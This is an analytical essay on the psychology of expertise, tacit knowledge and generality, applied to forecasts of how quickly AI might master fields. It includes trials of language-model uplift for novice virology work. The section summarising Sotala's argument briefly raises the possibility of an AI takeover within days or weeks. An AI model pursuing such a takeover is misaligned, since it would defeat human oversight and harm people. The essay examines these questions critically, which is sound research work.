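They use "purposeful practice" for training oneself towards a goal without such a teacher, as many chess players do, and "naive practice" for simply taking part in an activity or doing one's job as the work comes in. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies that met their criteria for purposeful or deliberate practice, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after a correction for unreliable measurement. Ericsson (2016) also complained that a later meta-analysis of sport had left out two studies in which individual training with a coach correlated with performance at 0.87 and 0.92.

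Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald answer that Ericsson changed the definition after seeing the results. In an earlier commentary he had rejected 87 of their 88 studies, including several of his own that he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. Their complaint is fair, since a theory is hard to test if its author can disqualify unfavourable studies afterwards. But Ericsson has a point about quality, because an hour with a good teacher is worth more than an hour of repetition, and counting hours doesn't measure that difference.

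The dispute matters most for ordinary jobs, where there is the least evidence. The figure for professions comes from seven results covering 321 people, including programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. With so few people, the true share could be several percent. And if most work is naive practice, hours on the job are a poor measure of deliberate practice. The military data measure plain experience instead. Experience accounted for about 3% of the variance in performance, and entrance-test scores accounted for about 4%, which leaves nearly all the differences between workers unexplained.

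### Fast learners with narrow skills

These findings seem contradictory because training in one field does little for performance in another, yet a test of general ability predicts performance in jobs that have little in common.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell offered a way to reconcile them in his investment theory. He distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. In his account, people invest their fluid intelligence in whatever they spend time learning. He thought this general ability determines how quickly someone gains skill in a field, but the skill applies only to that field.

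Suppose a person's skill in a field equals their learning rate multiplied by their hours of practice. Real learning slows down over time, but that does not affect the point. Ana gains two points of skill an hour and Ben gains one. Each spends 100 hours on law and 50 on chemistry. Ana ends up with 200 points in law and 100 in chemistry, and Ben with 100 and 50. Ana is better at both, so a psychologist who tested many people like them would find that law and chemistry scores correlate. But neither learned any chemistry by studying law. Both score zero in accounting, which neither has studied.

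The model reproduces both sets of findings. Changing the hours of practice in one field has little effect on performance in other fields, as in the transfer experiments, while differences in learning rate affect performance in almost every field, as in the ability-test studies.

Some of the job data fit this account well. Ability test scores correlate with performance in job training at about 0.50 on average, higher than most of their correlations with performance on the job. In a 1986 study, scores on the military entrance test correlated with job knowledge at 0.46. In their 2019 review, Hambrick and colleagues say one interpretation is that ability tests capture the basic mental processes people use to acquire information. However, the entrance test includes vocabulary and mathematics, so part of its correlation with job knowledge may reflect what people had already learned at school.

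It is harder to explain why the effect of ability persists. In the military data, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups shrank after the first year, from about ten points to five or six, but then persisted. If ability affected only how fast people learn, the gap should have closed once everyone had learned the job. Ability may also limit how good people eventually become, or it may keep helping because jobs keep presenting new problems. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman predicted that ability would stop mattering in jobs where the task never changes, since workers can do it automatically, but would still matter in jobs where the task varies. A test of this prediction on civilian workers gave mixed results.

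Van der Maas explains g by proposing that abilities correlate because they help one another to grow. If this is right, learning in one area speeds up learning in others, at least in childhood. This transfer would be slow and broad, so experiments lasting an hour could not detect it. The effect of schooling on intelligence test scores is compatible with this idea, but does not prove it.

The argument about AI and expertise depends on the distinction between learning rate and acquired skill. Someone with narrow skills can still have a very general ability to learn. Human experts may be narrow mainly because they run out of time. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has 80,000 hours, which is enough to master eight fields if each takes 10,000 hours, or 80 fields if each takes 1,000, even if nothing carries over from one field to the next.

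The finding that chess masters are no better than anyone else at medicine does not by itself show that AI must master fields slowly. How fast a system masters them depends on its learning rate, how much useful practice it can get in each field, and whether training raises its learning rate. In people, training seems to raise the rate only a little, since some or all of the small gain from schooling may be knowledge rather than faster learning. If training a model on many fields raises its learning rate substantially, the strong reading of the fast-automation argument is right. Otherwise, progress depends on how much developers can spend on each field.

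### Where experience produces skill

A high learning rate is no help if practice contains no information about what works. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) noticed that researchers disagreed about whether experts were any good partly because they had studied different experts. Those who studied decision-making had looked mainly at people such as clinical psychologists and found poor judgement. Those who studied thinking and memory had looked at people such as physicists and found impressive skill. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reproduces Shanteau's lists of occupations in which researchers had found good and poor performance:

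| Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|
| Accountants | Astrologers |
| Astronomers | Behavioural researchers |
| Chess masters | Clinical psychologists |
| Grain inspectors | Counsellors |
| Insurance analysts | Court judges |
| Livestock judges | Intelligence analysts |
| Mathematicians | Lie-detector examiners |
| Photo interpreters | Parole officers |
| Physicists | Personnel selectors |
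| Soil judges | Psychiatrists |
| Test pilots | Stockbrokers |
| Weather forecasters | Student admissions officers |

Nearly everyone in the right-hand column has to judge what people will do, while most of those in the left-hand column judge things. Shanteau also pointed to tasks that repeat, problems that stay still while the expert examines them, and feedback on the result. The lists summarise research up to 1992 and don't come from a single test applied to every occupation. They also don't measure how clever the people in each column are; psychiatrists and judges, for example, have to pass difficult examinations.

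Kahneman and Klein started with opposite views of expert judgment. Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who usually thought of only one plan, imagined how it would play out and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. This approach generally worked. Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident after each new interview.

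Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that people develop reliable intuition under two conditions. The environment must be valid, meaning that its cues reliably point to outcomes, and people must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders can develop such intuition because burning buildings usually show some sign before they collapse, and commanders see many fires. Stock traders have almost nothing to learn from, because a share's price already reflects whatever public information might help to predict it. Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone's intuition is reliable, because a lucky guess feels the same as a skilled judgment.

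The same person can meet the conditions in one part of a job but not in another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. For forecasts of automation, the useful unit is therefore often the task rather than the occupation.

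Even when cues are only weakly informative, a statistical formula can often make better use of them than a person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared expert judgement with formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63, the experts in eight, and the rest showed no real difference. Much of the formulas' advantage came from giving the same answer to the same evidence every time. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg built a simple formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians who had diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Some of the poor performance on Shanteau's list therefore reflects human inconsistency, which software can avoid. But formulas were still often wrong in these fields, and researchers could build them only where somebody had recorded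 the outcomes of many similar cases.

Macnamara's results are consistent with this. Practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in flight.

### Kind and wicked environments

Misleading feedback can make people worse at a task, while missing feedback leaves them where they started. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes **kind** learning environments, where feedback is prompt and accurate, from **wicked** ones, where it teaches the wrong lesson. His best-known example is a doctor in the early twentieth century who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with unwashed hands and infected many of them, so his predictions came true and each new case made him more confident.

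Most wicked environments are less dramatic. A manager who interviews applicants sees how the people she hired turn out, but not how the rejected ones would have done. If most of her recruits do well, she may credit her judgement even when almost anyone could have done the job. The same gap in the data causes range restriction, and it may help explain why personnel selectors are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. More experience will not fix the problem unless she hires some applicants at random, which few firms are willing to do.

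### Weather forecasters and political forecasters

Weather forecasters and political forecasters both predict complicated systems, but they learn under different conditions. A weather forecaster predicts the same few quantities every day, such as temperature and rainfall, and finds out within a day or two whether the forecast was right. Weather forecasters learn less about rare events, and are worse at predicting hail than rain.

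Philip Tetlock spent 15 years collecting experts' long-range forecasts of political and economic events, and published the results in 2005. The experts were no more accurate than untrained people who read the newspapers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment rather than the experts. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Nobody could have foreseen such accidents, and their effects grow with time.

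Poor feedback could also explain Tetlock's finding. Long-range political forecasters rarely get clear feedback, so their failure doesn't show how much they could learn if they did. Some forecasters have since done much better on political questions that resolve within about a year. The earlier failure may therefore have come partly from a lack of practice at questions with clear answers, and not only from politics being unpredictable. Success on these shorter-range questions doesn't show, however, that anyone can predict politics decades ahead.

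A field's validity can also change. A century ago forecasters could say little about the weather several days ahead. Satellites, denser measurements, faster computers and better models of the atmosphere have since made useful forecasts at that range possible. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported in 2015 that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was by then as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Forecasts improved because forecasters had new cues, better ways of using them and a daily record of their own errors to learn from, not because the atmosphere had become more regular. Forecasters can now see further ahead, but small errors in the initial measurements still grow until a forecast becomes useless.

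Validity can also fall. A formula for approving loans may stop working when the economy changes, and experienced firefighters may misjudge a skyscraper whose heat shielding is damaged in a way they have never seen.

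## Tacit knowledge: case histories and laboratory trials

Even people who have learned from years of good feedback often can't explain what they know. In 1966 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and Polanyi worked out that the radius of the turn should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of lean. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and memorising it wouldn't keep a beginner upright, because nobody can do the calculation in time.

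The bicycle example shows two separate obstacles to teaching a skill. Skilled people may be unable to put what they do into words, and a learner may be unable to use an explanation even if there is one. The first obstacle is a problem for a machine that learns from text, but the second may not be, since a computer can do the calculation quickly enough to use the result.

### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins describes how physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could assemble the simplest version in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which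 the technique had spread.

None of the people interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several groups had tried and there was plenty to read. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or people who moved between them. Often a laboratory tried and failed after a first visit, then made more visits and calls. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it work and gave up.

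The papers were inadequate partly because some authors withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and visitors often did not know what to ask.

In other cases nobody knew which details mattered. In a later interview (Physics Today's *Q&A*, 2021), Collins gives the example of a wire between two parts of the laser. A circuit diagram doesn't show how long the wires are, so people who worked from one naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser copied its metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode.

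Written instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A second laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Collins left open the possibility that text could be enough. He pointed out that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and two European laboratories were only about six months behind the Canadians in building a later version. Towards the end of his study, a much more detailed article appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American group decided to follow it, but phoned its authors first and changed the electrode material as a result. The study shows that the early papers were not enough, and that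 contact was the usual remedy.

Russian physicists measured how little energy a vibrating piece of sapphire loses, and Western laboratories first repeated the result 20 years later, in 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Skills that can die out

If a skill exists only in people, it can disappear when they retire or die. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, use the historical record and interviews with designers to argue that this could happen to nuclear weapons design. They say that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, anyone starting again would have to partly reinvent the weapons, even though the textbooks would survive.

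The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives some of the history. Soviet physicists set out to copy an American design, using a detailed description from a spy. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to produce the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project. Decades later, American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even very large simulation programs did not remove the need for human judgement. By then the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

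The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the effort went into producing the necessary material in a country that the war had devastated. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and do not rule out that people willing to accept a cruder result could work faster.

In both histories, people without the tacit knowledge eventually recreated it by trial and error. This suggests that gaps in the written record would slow an AI system down where it can run its own experiments, and could stop it where it can't. The length of the delay depends on how long each attempt takes and what it costs.

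### Whether a machine could acquire it

Collins later decided that "tacit knowledge" covered three different kinds of knowledge, which he calls relational, somatic and collective in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

**Relational** tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that anyone needs it. The length of the wire in the laser is an example, once somebody has noticed that it matters. A machine can learn such knowledge from text once someone writes it down, and often from recordings before that. For example, a photograph of a working laser would have shown where the capacitor went. The obstacle is access, because much of this knowledge concerns one workplace and is in its conversations and private files. Tests of AI usually leave out this kind of context.

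**Somatic** tacit knowledge is physical skill that people can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Text does little to convey it, but sensors can measure a bicycle's lean directly, and a machine can practise by trial and error, much of it in simulation. Engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. Giving machines this kind of knowledge is therefore an engineering problem, though engineers still have to make it work cheaply and reliably outside the laboratory.

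**Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes as the community does. The standard example is the rules of a language. According to Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book on the subject, cycling needs this kind too, because a cyclist has to get through traffic as well as balance. A cyclist who moves to another city may have to relearn when a driver's glance means "go ahead".

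Collins has long considered collective tacit knowledge the hardest kind for machines, because people acquire it by living among others. Language models have weakened that argument, since they write fluently without having lived among people. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins accepts that they learn in a way much closer to human socialisation than older programs did. But he argues that they miss its first stage, in which small children learn what is true from a few people they trust. A model starts instead with the internet, where every opinion appears side by side. He thinks this explains why ChatGPT invented books when he asked it who he was.

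In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, the philosopher Stephen Turner disputes that communities hold knowledge, arguing that people's social capacities for understanding one another explain the same facts. If he is right, a machine would need only enough interaction with people to learn how they understand things, not membership of a group.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, describe a gap in what language models know that more text of the usual kind would not fill. When physicists who study gravitational waves decided to ignore a paper from the fringe of their field, they relied on what they had learned from talking to each other, mostly in closed groups. Language models learn from what people write, so they are least reliable on new science that experts are still arguing about in person. Recordings could give models some of these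 conversations if the experts agreed to make them. Collins and Thorne write that models "cannot or do not currently" have access to this talk, which leaves open whether the limit is permanent.

Collins and Thorne also doubt that models reason. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of a famous puzzle about a game show, but within a year or so models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to what people had written about the puzzle in the meantime, or to corrections by developers. They then invented another version, on which models and people gave very different answers, and predicted that models would soon catch up for the same reasons. But better reasoning would produce the same result. Tests on problems that nobody has discussed are more informative, and GPT-6 Astra's high scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to attribute to earlier writing about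 those games.

### Talking about a field and working in it

Collins spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and found that he could argue with them about technical questions, although he could not do their job. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this **interactional expertise**, the ability to talk about a field as its members do. It includes an understanding of the work, and someone can acquire it just by talking to practitioners, who also have **contributory expertise**, the ability to do the work.

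After nearly a decade in the field, Collins passed as a physicist in a test where judges who knew the subject compared his written answers with those of a real physicist. It helped him that the rules banned mathematical and personal questions and that the organisers edited the answers to hide differences in style. Collins and Evans also tested whether people who had been blind from a very early age could talk like sighted people. They expected to find a limit and were surprised not to find one.

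They propose that someone who has learned only a field's language could, in principle, match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture and admit that it may be wrong, since it is hard to find people who have been completely immersed in a field's talk without ever practising it.

A language model trained on text is nearly such a case. If the conjecture is right, even good answers to subtle questions about practical work are weak evidence that a model could do the work. Collins, for example, could discuss the noise in a detector without being able to build one.

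However, interactional expertise is enough for much skilled work. Collins and Evans say that managers of technical projects depend on it, as do scientists who review papers and grant applications outside their specialty, and sports coaches who never played. In fields whose product consists of words or symbols, there is also little distance between talking and doing, because writing a correct proof is doing mathematics and writing a working program is doing software engineering. In mathematics, this gives the models an advantage over Collins, whose test had to leave out the mathematical part of physics.

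The comparison between Collins and a language model may also fail in the other direction, because Collins learned by talking to physicists who corrected him, while a model learns mostly from finished documents. He and Evans suspect that people lose fluency in a field's language without continued contact with those who do the work. A model would similarly go out of date after training unless it could look up what had changed.

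### Learning the rule from examples

In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to a problem that had held back automation for decades. Programmers had to write down every step a computer should take, so they struggled to automate tasks that people do without being able to explain how, such as recognising a face or driving through traffic. Collins recounts that in the 1980s AI researchers interviewed experts in many fields and turned their answers into rules. The resulting programs lacked whatever the experts could not put into words, including when it is acceptable to break a rule.

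Machine learning avoids this problem because nobody has to state the rule. To build a system that recognises faces, developers train a neural network on many photographs labelled with the right names, until it recognises people in photographs that were not used in training. Neither the developers nor the people who labelled the photographs could say what rule it uses. The formulas that Goldberg derived from clinicians' diagnoses were a simple early version of the same idea.

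This method requires recorded examples that contain the cues experts use, and some way to tell good decisions from bad ones. A network trained on a doctor's typed notes cannot learn how the patient's skin felt if the doctor never mentioned it. Where experts' judgement is poor, as in many occupations on Shanteau's list, the network will learn to imitate poor judgement. Polanyi's paradox has therefore become largely a question of what data exist for each field and what it would cost to collect more.

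### Putting experts' decisions into words

When a network learns a skill from examples, the rule behind the skill usually stays hidden. But a language model can also describe patterns, so it might be able to tell people what experts do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring.

The researchers used an existing set of 700 online conversations between tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each conversation ended with a mistake by the child. The data paired each mistake with the novice tutor's original reply and the reply an experienced teacher would have given. The researchers gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to work out the steps in the experts' thinking. For comparison, they used a three-step method that earlier researchers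 had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

About 450 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics then wrote replies to children's mistakes. Some had the model's steps as guidance, some had the experts' steps, and some had none. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful and caring they were. Without guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points lower than the experts on average. With the experts' steps, the gap was 0.43 points. With the model's steps, the novices scored slightly higher than the experts, but the difference was too small to be meaningful.

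The examples made the difference. When GPT-4o wrote its steps without seeing any conversations, they helped novices no more than the experts' steps did.

The model's finding was fairly modest, though. Its advantage over the experts' steps came from more caring replies, with no clear difference in usefulness. In its list, tutors acknowledge the child's effort at the start and end with encouragement. The experts' method also included encouragement, but only as one of ten possible strategies. So the experts had been able to put it into words, but had given it less weight than they did in practice. The scoring is also weak, because a model that tends to recommend warm replies may also tend to score them highly, and nobody measured whether any child learned more. The study shows that examples can reveal things that interviews miss, but mathematics tutoring by text is an easy case, because everything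 the expert did is in the transcript.

### Answering questions and doing the work

Virology is a harder case, because virologists work with their hands and learn much of what they know from colleagues in the lab. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, asks about practical problems that come up in experiments. In the original study, OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while specialists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions matched to their own fields. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers only the 107 questions without images, gives a similar human score of 21.1%.

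Beginners can also gain this advantage by using models when the task is to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which novices with access to language models averaged 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the internet. Across all the tests in the trial, which took place entirely on screen, access to models roughly quadrupled the odds of a correct answer.

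Results in a real laboratory were very different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance and had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that stand in for a demanding virology procedure. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

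The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

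People with language models did better on some secondary measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through the steps of most tasks. The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

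| Study | Who did the task | With models | Without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology test, 2025 | o3 alone; specialists alone | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| Virology test, on-screen trial | Novices | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Laboratory trial, three central tasks | Novices | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row could have several explanations other than models lacking tacit knowledge. One is that the trial was too small for the success rates it found. Its designers had expected about 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

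The two kinds of study also test different things. Experts wrote the questions in the virology test, so they had already noticed what was going wrong and described it in the right terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to do this alone, and may not recognise a bad answer. Forty per cent of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, and Hong and colleagues suggest that many did not know how to use the models effectively. However, heavier users did no better than lighter ones, at least in growing cells.

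Some of the failures came from a lack of explicit knowledge, not of manual skill. In one of the central tasks, participants had to choose the right materials before they could begin, and the models often gave them wrong answers. Later models may well have the knowledge they needed. The trial used the leading models of mid-2025, so its results are a poor guide to what people could do with current ones.

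There is some evidence of a limit on what text can convey. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues think this is because some techniques are easier to show than to describe. To find out how much of the limit comes from text itself, researchers would need a third group who could send written questions to a human expert. If that group did no better than the group with models, the obstacle would be written communication or the beginners' manual skill, rather than a gap in the models' knowledge. The trial also did not test whether an AI system could do the work itself, either with robots or by instructing an experienced technician.

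More than half of the beginners who had the internet but no models learned to grow cells within eight weeks. This was supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor, because it depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The beginners had videos, a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they wanted, and they could see within days whether their cells were alive.

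## Arguments for and against carrying the human findings over to AI

People become experts by practising in a field and getting feedback that is clear and quick enough to learn from. AI systems may need less practice and feedback than people do, or may need just as much but get it far more easily. Some of the best-known arguments on the subject are about what counts as intelligence, and have little bearing on how fast AI could learn a new field.

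### Practice without the years

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala applies the research on expertise directly to AI. The argument has five steps:

1. Expertise consists of mental representations specific to a field, which let an expert see what matters, what will happen next and what to do. People build them through practice with feedback.
2. Machine-learning systems also learn representations from data, and nobody has offered a serious rival account of how expertise could work.
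3. So AI systems will also need practice and feedback in each field.
4. Machines could get both much faster than people do.
5. So nobody can set a practical minimum on the time AI would need to pass human experts, and even a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible.

The first three steps accept most of what psychologists have found about human experts, so the argument depends on the fourth. Sotala supports it mainly by arguing that a learner can get feedback from records. Chess players, for example, spend more time studying published games than playing opponents, predicting the grandmaster's next move and then looking it up. A person can study only one game at a time, but a machine could study vast numbers at once, and could learn about social life from emails, forums and videos in the same way. Sotala expects mathematics and software security to need little contact with the outside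 world, but thinks physics would probably require new experiments.

Most records don't let a reader find out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Chess games are an exception, because the rules settle what is legal and who has won, so a student who prefers a different move can play it out. Someone reading the transcript of a negotiation can't find out how the other side would have answered a different offer. It is therefore easier to learn from records what people do than how to do better. This is less of a problem where many people tried different things in similar conditions, since comparing their results can partly replace an experiment.

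Sotala also argues that human learning speed is probably not close to a natural ceiling. The width of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy limit brain size, and neither limit depends on how useful more intelligence would be. Extra ability also remains useful at the top of the human range. In a long-running study of exceptionally able young people, 3% of the most able quarter later won tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4% of the least able quarter.

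This makes it likely that something could learn faster than people do, but it doesn't show how much faster. If nobody knows the minimum time, it could be a month or thirty years. The fifth step means only that research on expertise can't rule out a fast outcome.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had an earlier version of this argument on a shared blog in 2008. Hanson thought that a capable mind needs a huge stock of field-specific knowledge and tools, which many people would build up through many small insights. He therefore expected AI to improve gradually, with no single project far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that a few insights into a general architecture could let one system acquire the rest by itself and far surpass all others.

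Language models have given some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The same basic architecture learns law, chemistry and programming, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But it learns them from a written record that people took centuries to produce, and rival developers have stayed fairly close to one another in capability, which fits Hanson's view.

### Many narrow skills or one general one

In 2025 David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell proposed a demanding standard for intelligence, which Kilov describes and disputes. They think intelligence means doing "more with less" by using a few compact ideas to solve many different problems. Their main example is the inverse square law, which describes gravity, electric force and the way sound fades with distance. They contrast this with systems that only gain abilities as they grow. For example, when developers scaled language models from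 6 billion to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose from 1% to 80%. In their view, a large collection of such abilities is not enough for intelligence.

Kilov replies that most human experts would fail this test too, so a machine made of many narrow skills has as good a claim to intelligence as they do. Besides the experiments on chess, surgery and bridge, Kilov cites a study in which graduates who had taken economics answered everyday economic questions no better than those who had not. In another, expert radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. In 1998 Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier, because this time both players had a computer to calculate tactics.

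Famous scientists who seem to find one unifying idea after another are harder for this view to explain. Kilov suggests that many of them were lucky. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about 200 will get at least 15 heads by chance. (The paper puts the number at about ten, so the correction strengthens its point.) In support, Kilov cites evidence that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their work.

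Even if Kilov is right about the word "intelligence", forecasters still need to know what each narrow skill costs to build. If covering the economy takes a million specialised modules, they would cost $100 billion at $100,000 each, which large companies could raise, but $10 trillion at $10 million each. AI built this way also couldn't do a new kind of job until somebody built a module for it.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell have better evidence on this point. They cite experiments in which spoken instructions prepared people for an unfamiliar task in minutes, while other primates needed long training by trial and error to be equally prepared. Kilov's examples, like most transfer experiments, don't measure how quickly people learn something new.

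Some people also do well on subjects they have never worked in. Sotala describes the "superforecasters", the most accurate participants in a forecasting tournament that Philip Tetlock helped run. They had no special expertise in most of the subjects but beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Their forecasts of events 300 days away were more accurate than other participants' forecasts at 100 days.

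One of them had to judge whether tests on the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, would find polonium. He first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years, and then listed the ways it might have got into the remains. But he settled the first point by reading a report by Swiss scientists. His general skill was finding and combining specialists' knowledge, which works only where specialists have written down what they know.

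### General and universal intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Kilov that people are specialists. They argue that evolution adapted people to survive in the physical world, and that people feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, in their view, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer plays far better. Unlike Kilov, they conclude that developers should stop aiming for generality and build specialised systems, and judge them by how quickly they learn new and useful tasks.

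LeCun, a co-author, made the same case on a podcast, and Hassabis replied publicly. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would perform well in every environment a computer could simulate. A general one has an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis thinks brains and today's large AI models both come close to having such an architecture. He finds it remarkable that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering can play chess as well as Carlsen does, or that people invented chess at all.

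Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have too little time and memory to handle more than a tiny sliver of all possible problems. Both sides have a point, but neither point helps much with forecasting. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out every step of a chess program. At one position a minute, they would need 19 years to examine ten million positions, which a fast program can do in about a second. We therefore can't predict what a system will learn by 2030 from what it could learn given unlimited time. But the "tiny sliver" is small only compared with all possible problems, most of which nobody will ever want solved.

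### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. The theorems show that all methods of learning or search perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

A small example shows why. Suppose mushrooms are either red or brown and either tall or short, which makes four kinds, and each kind is either safe or poisonous. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible worlds. A learner finds out about three kinds and has to guess the fourth. Exactly two worlds always fit what it has seen, one in which the fourth kind is safe and one in which it is poisonous. Any rule for guessing is therefore right in eight of the 16 worlds. Guessing that a brown mushroom is safe because other brown ones were safe does no better on average than guessing the opposite.

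The result depends on giving every possible world equal weight. Almost all of those worlds have no pattern, especially when there are many more than four kinds of thing. In the real world, similar mushrooms tend to have similar effects, and a learner that expects this will do better than one that doesn't. Hassabis accepts that any practical system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it is learning. Whether one learner can be good at law, chemistry and accounting depends on how much the three have in common, which the theorems don't show.

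Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But the economy has a finite number of occupations, and the 1950 United States census listed 270.

The practical evidence for specialisation is better. When developers train one network on several tasks, the tasks can compete for its capacity, and it can perform worse on each. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, succeeded with a design and training data chosen for that one problem. LeCun likewise notes in a conversation with James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, though there is hope for more generic models.

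However, Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that a single model might match a specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one, as some large models already do. It would not matter to customers whether those parts were in one model or spread across many. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that, as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that works on them. If the same is true of other fields, developers could extend a system to them without first gathering experts' insights, though they would still need data.

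### Learning efficiently and learning fast

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill comes from a 2019 paper, which also gives a formula for it. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of:

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

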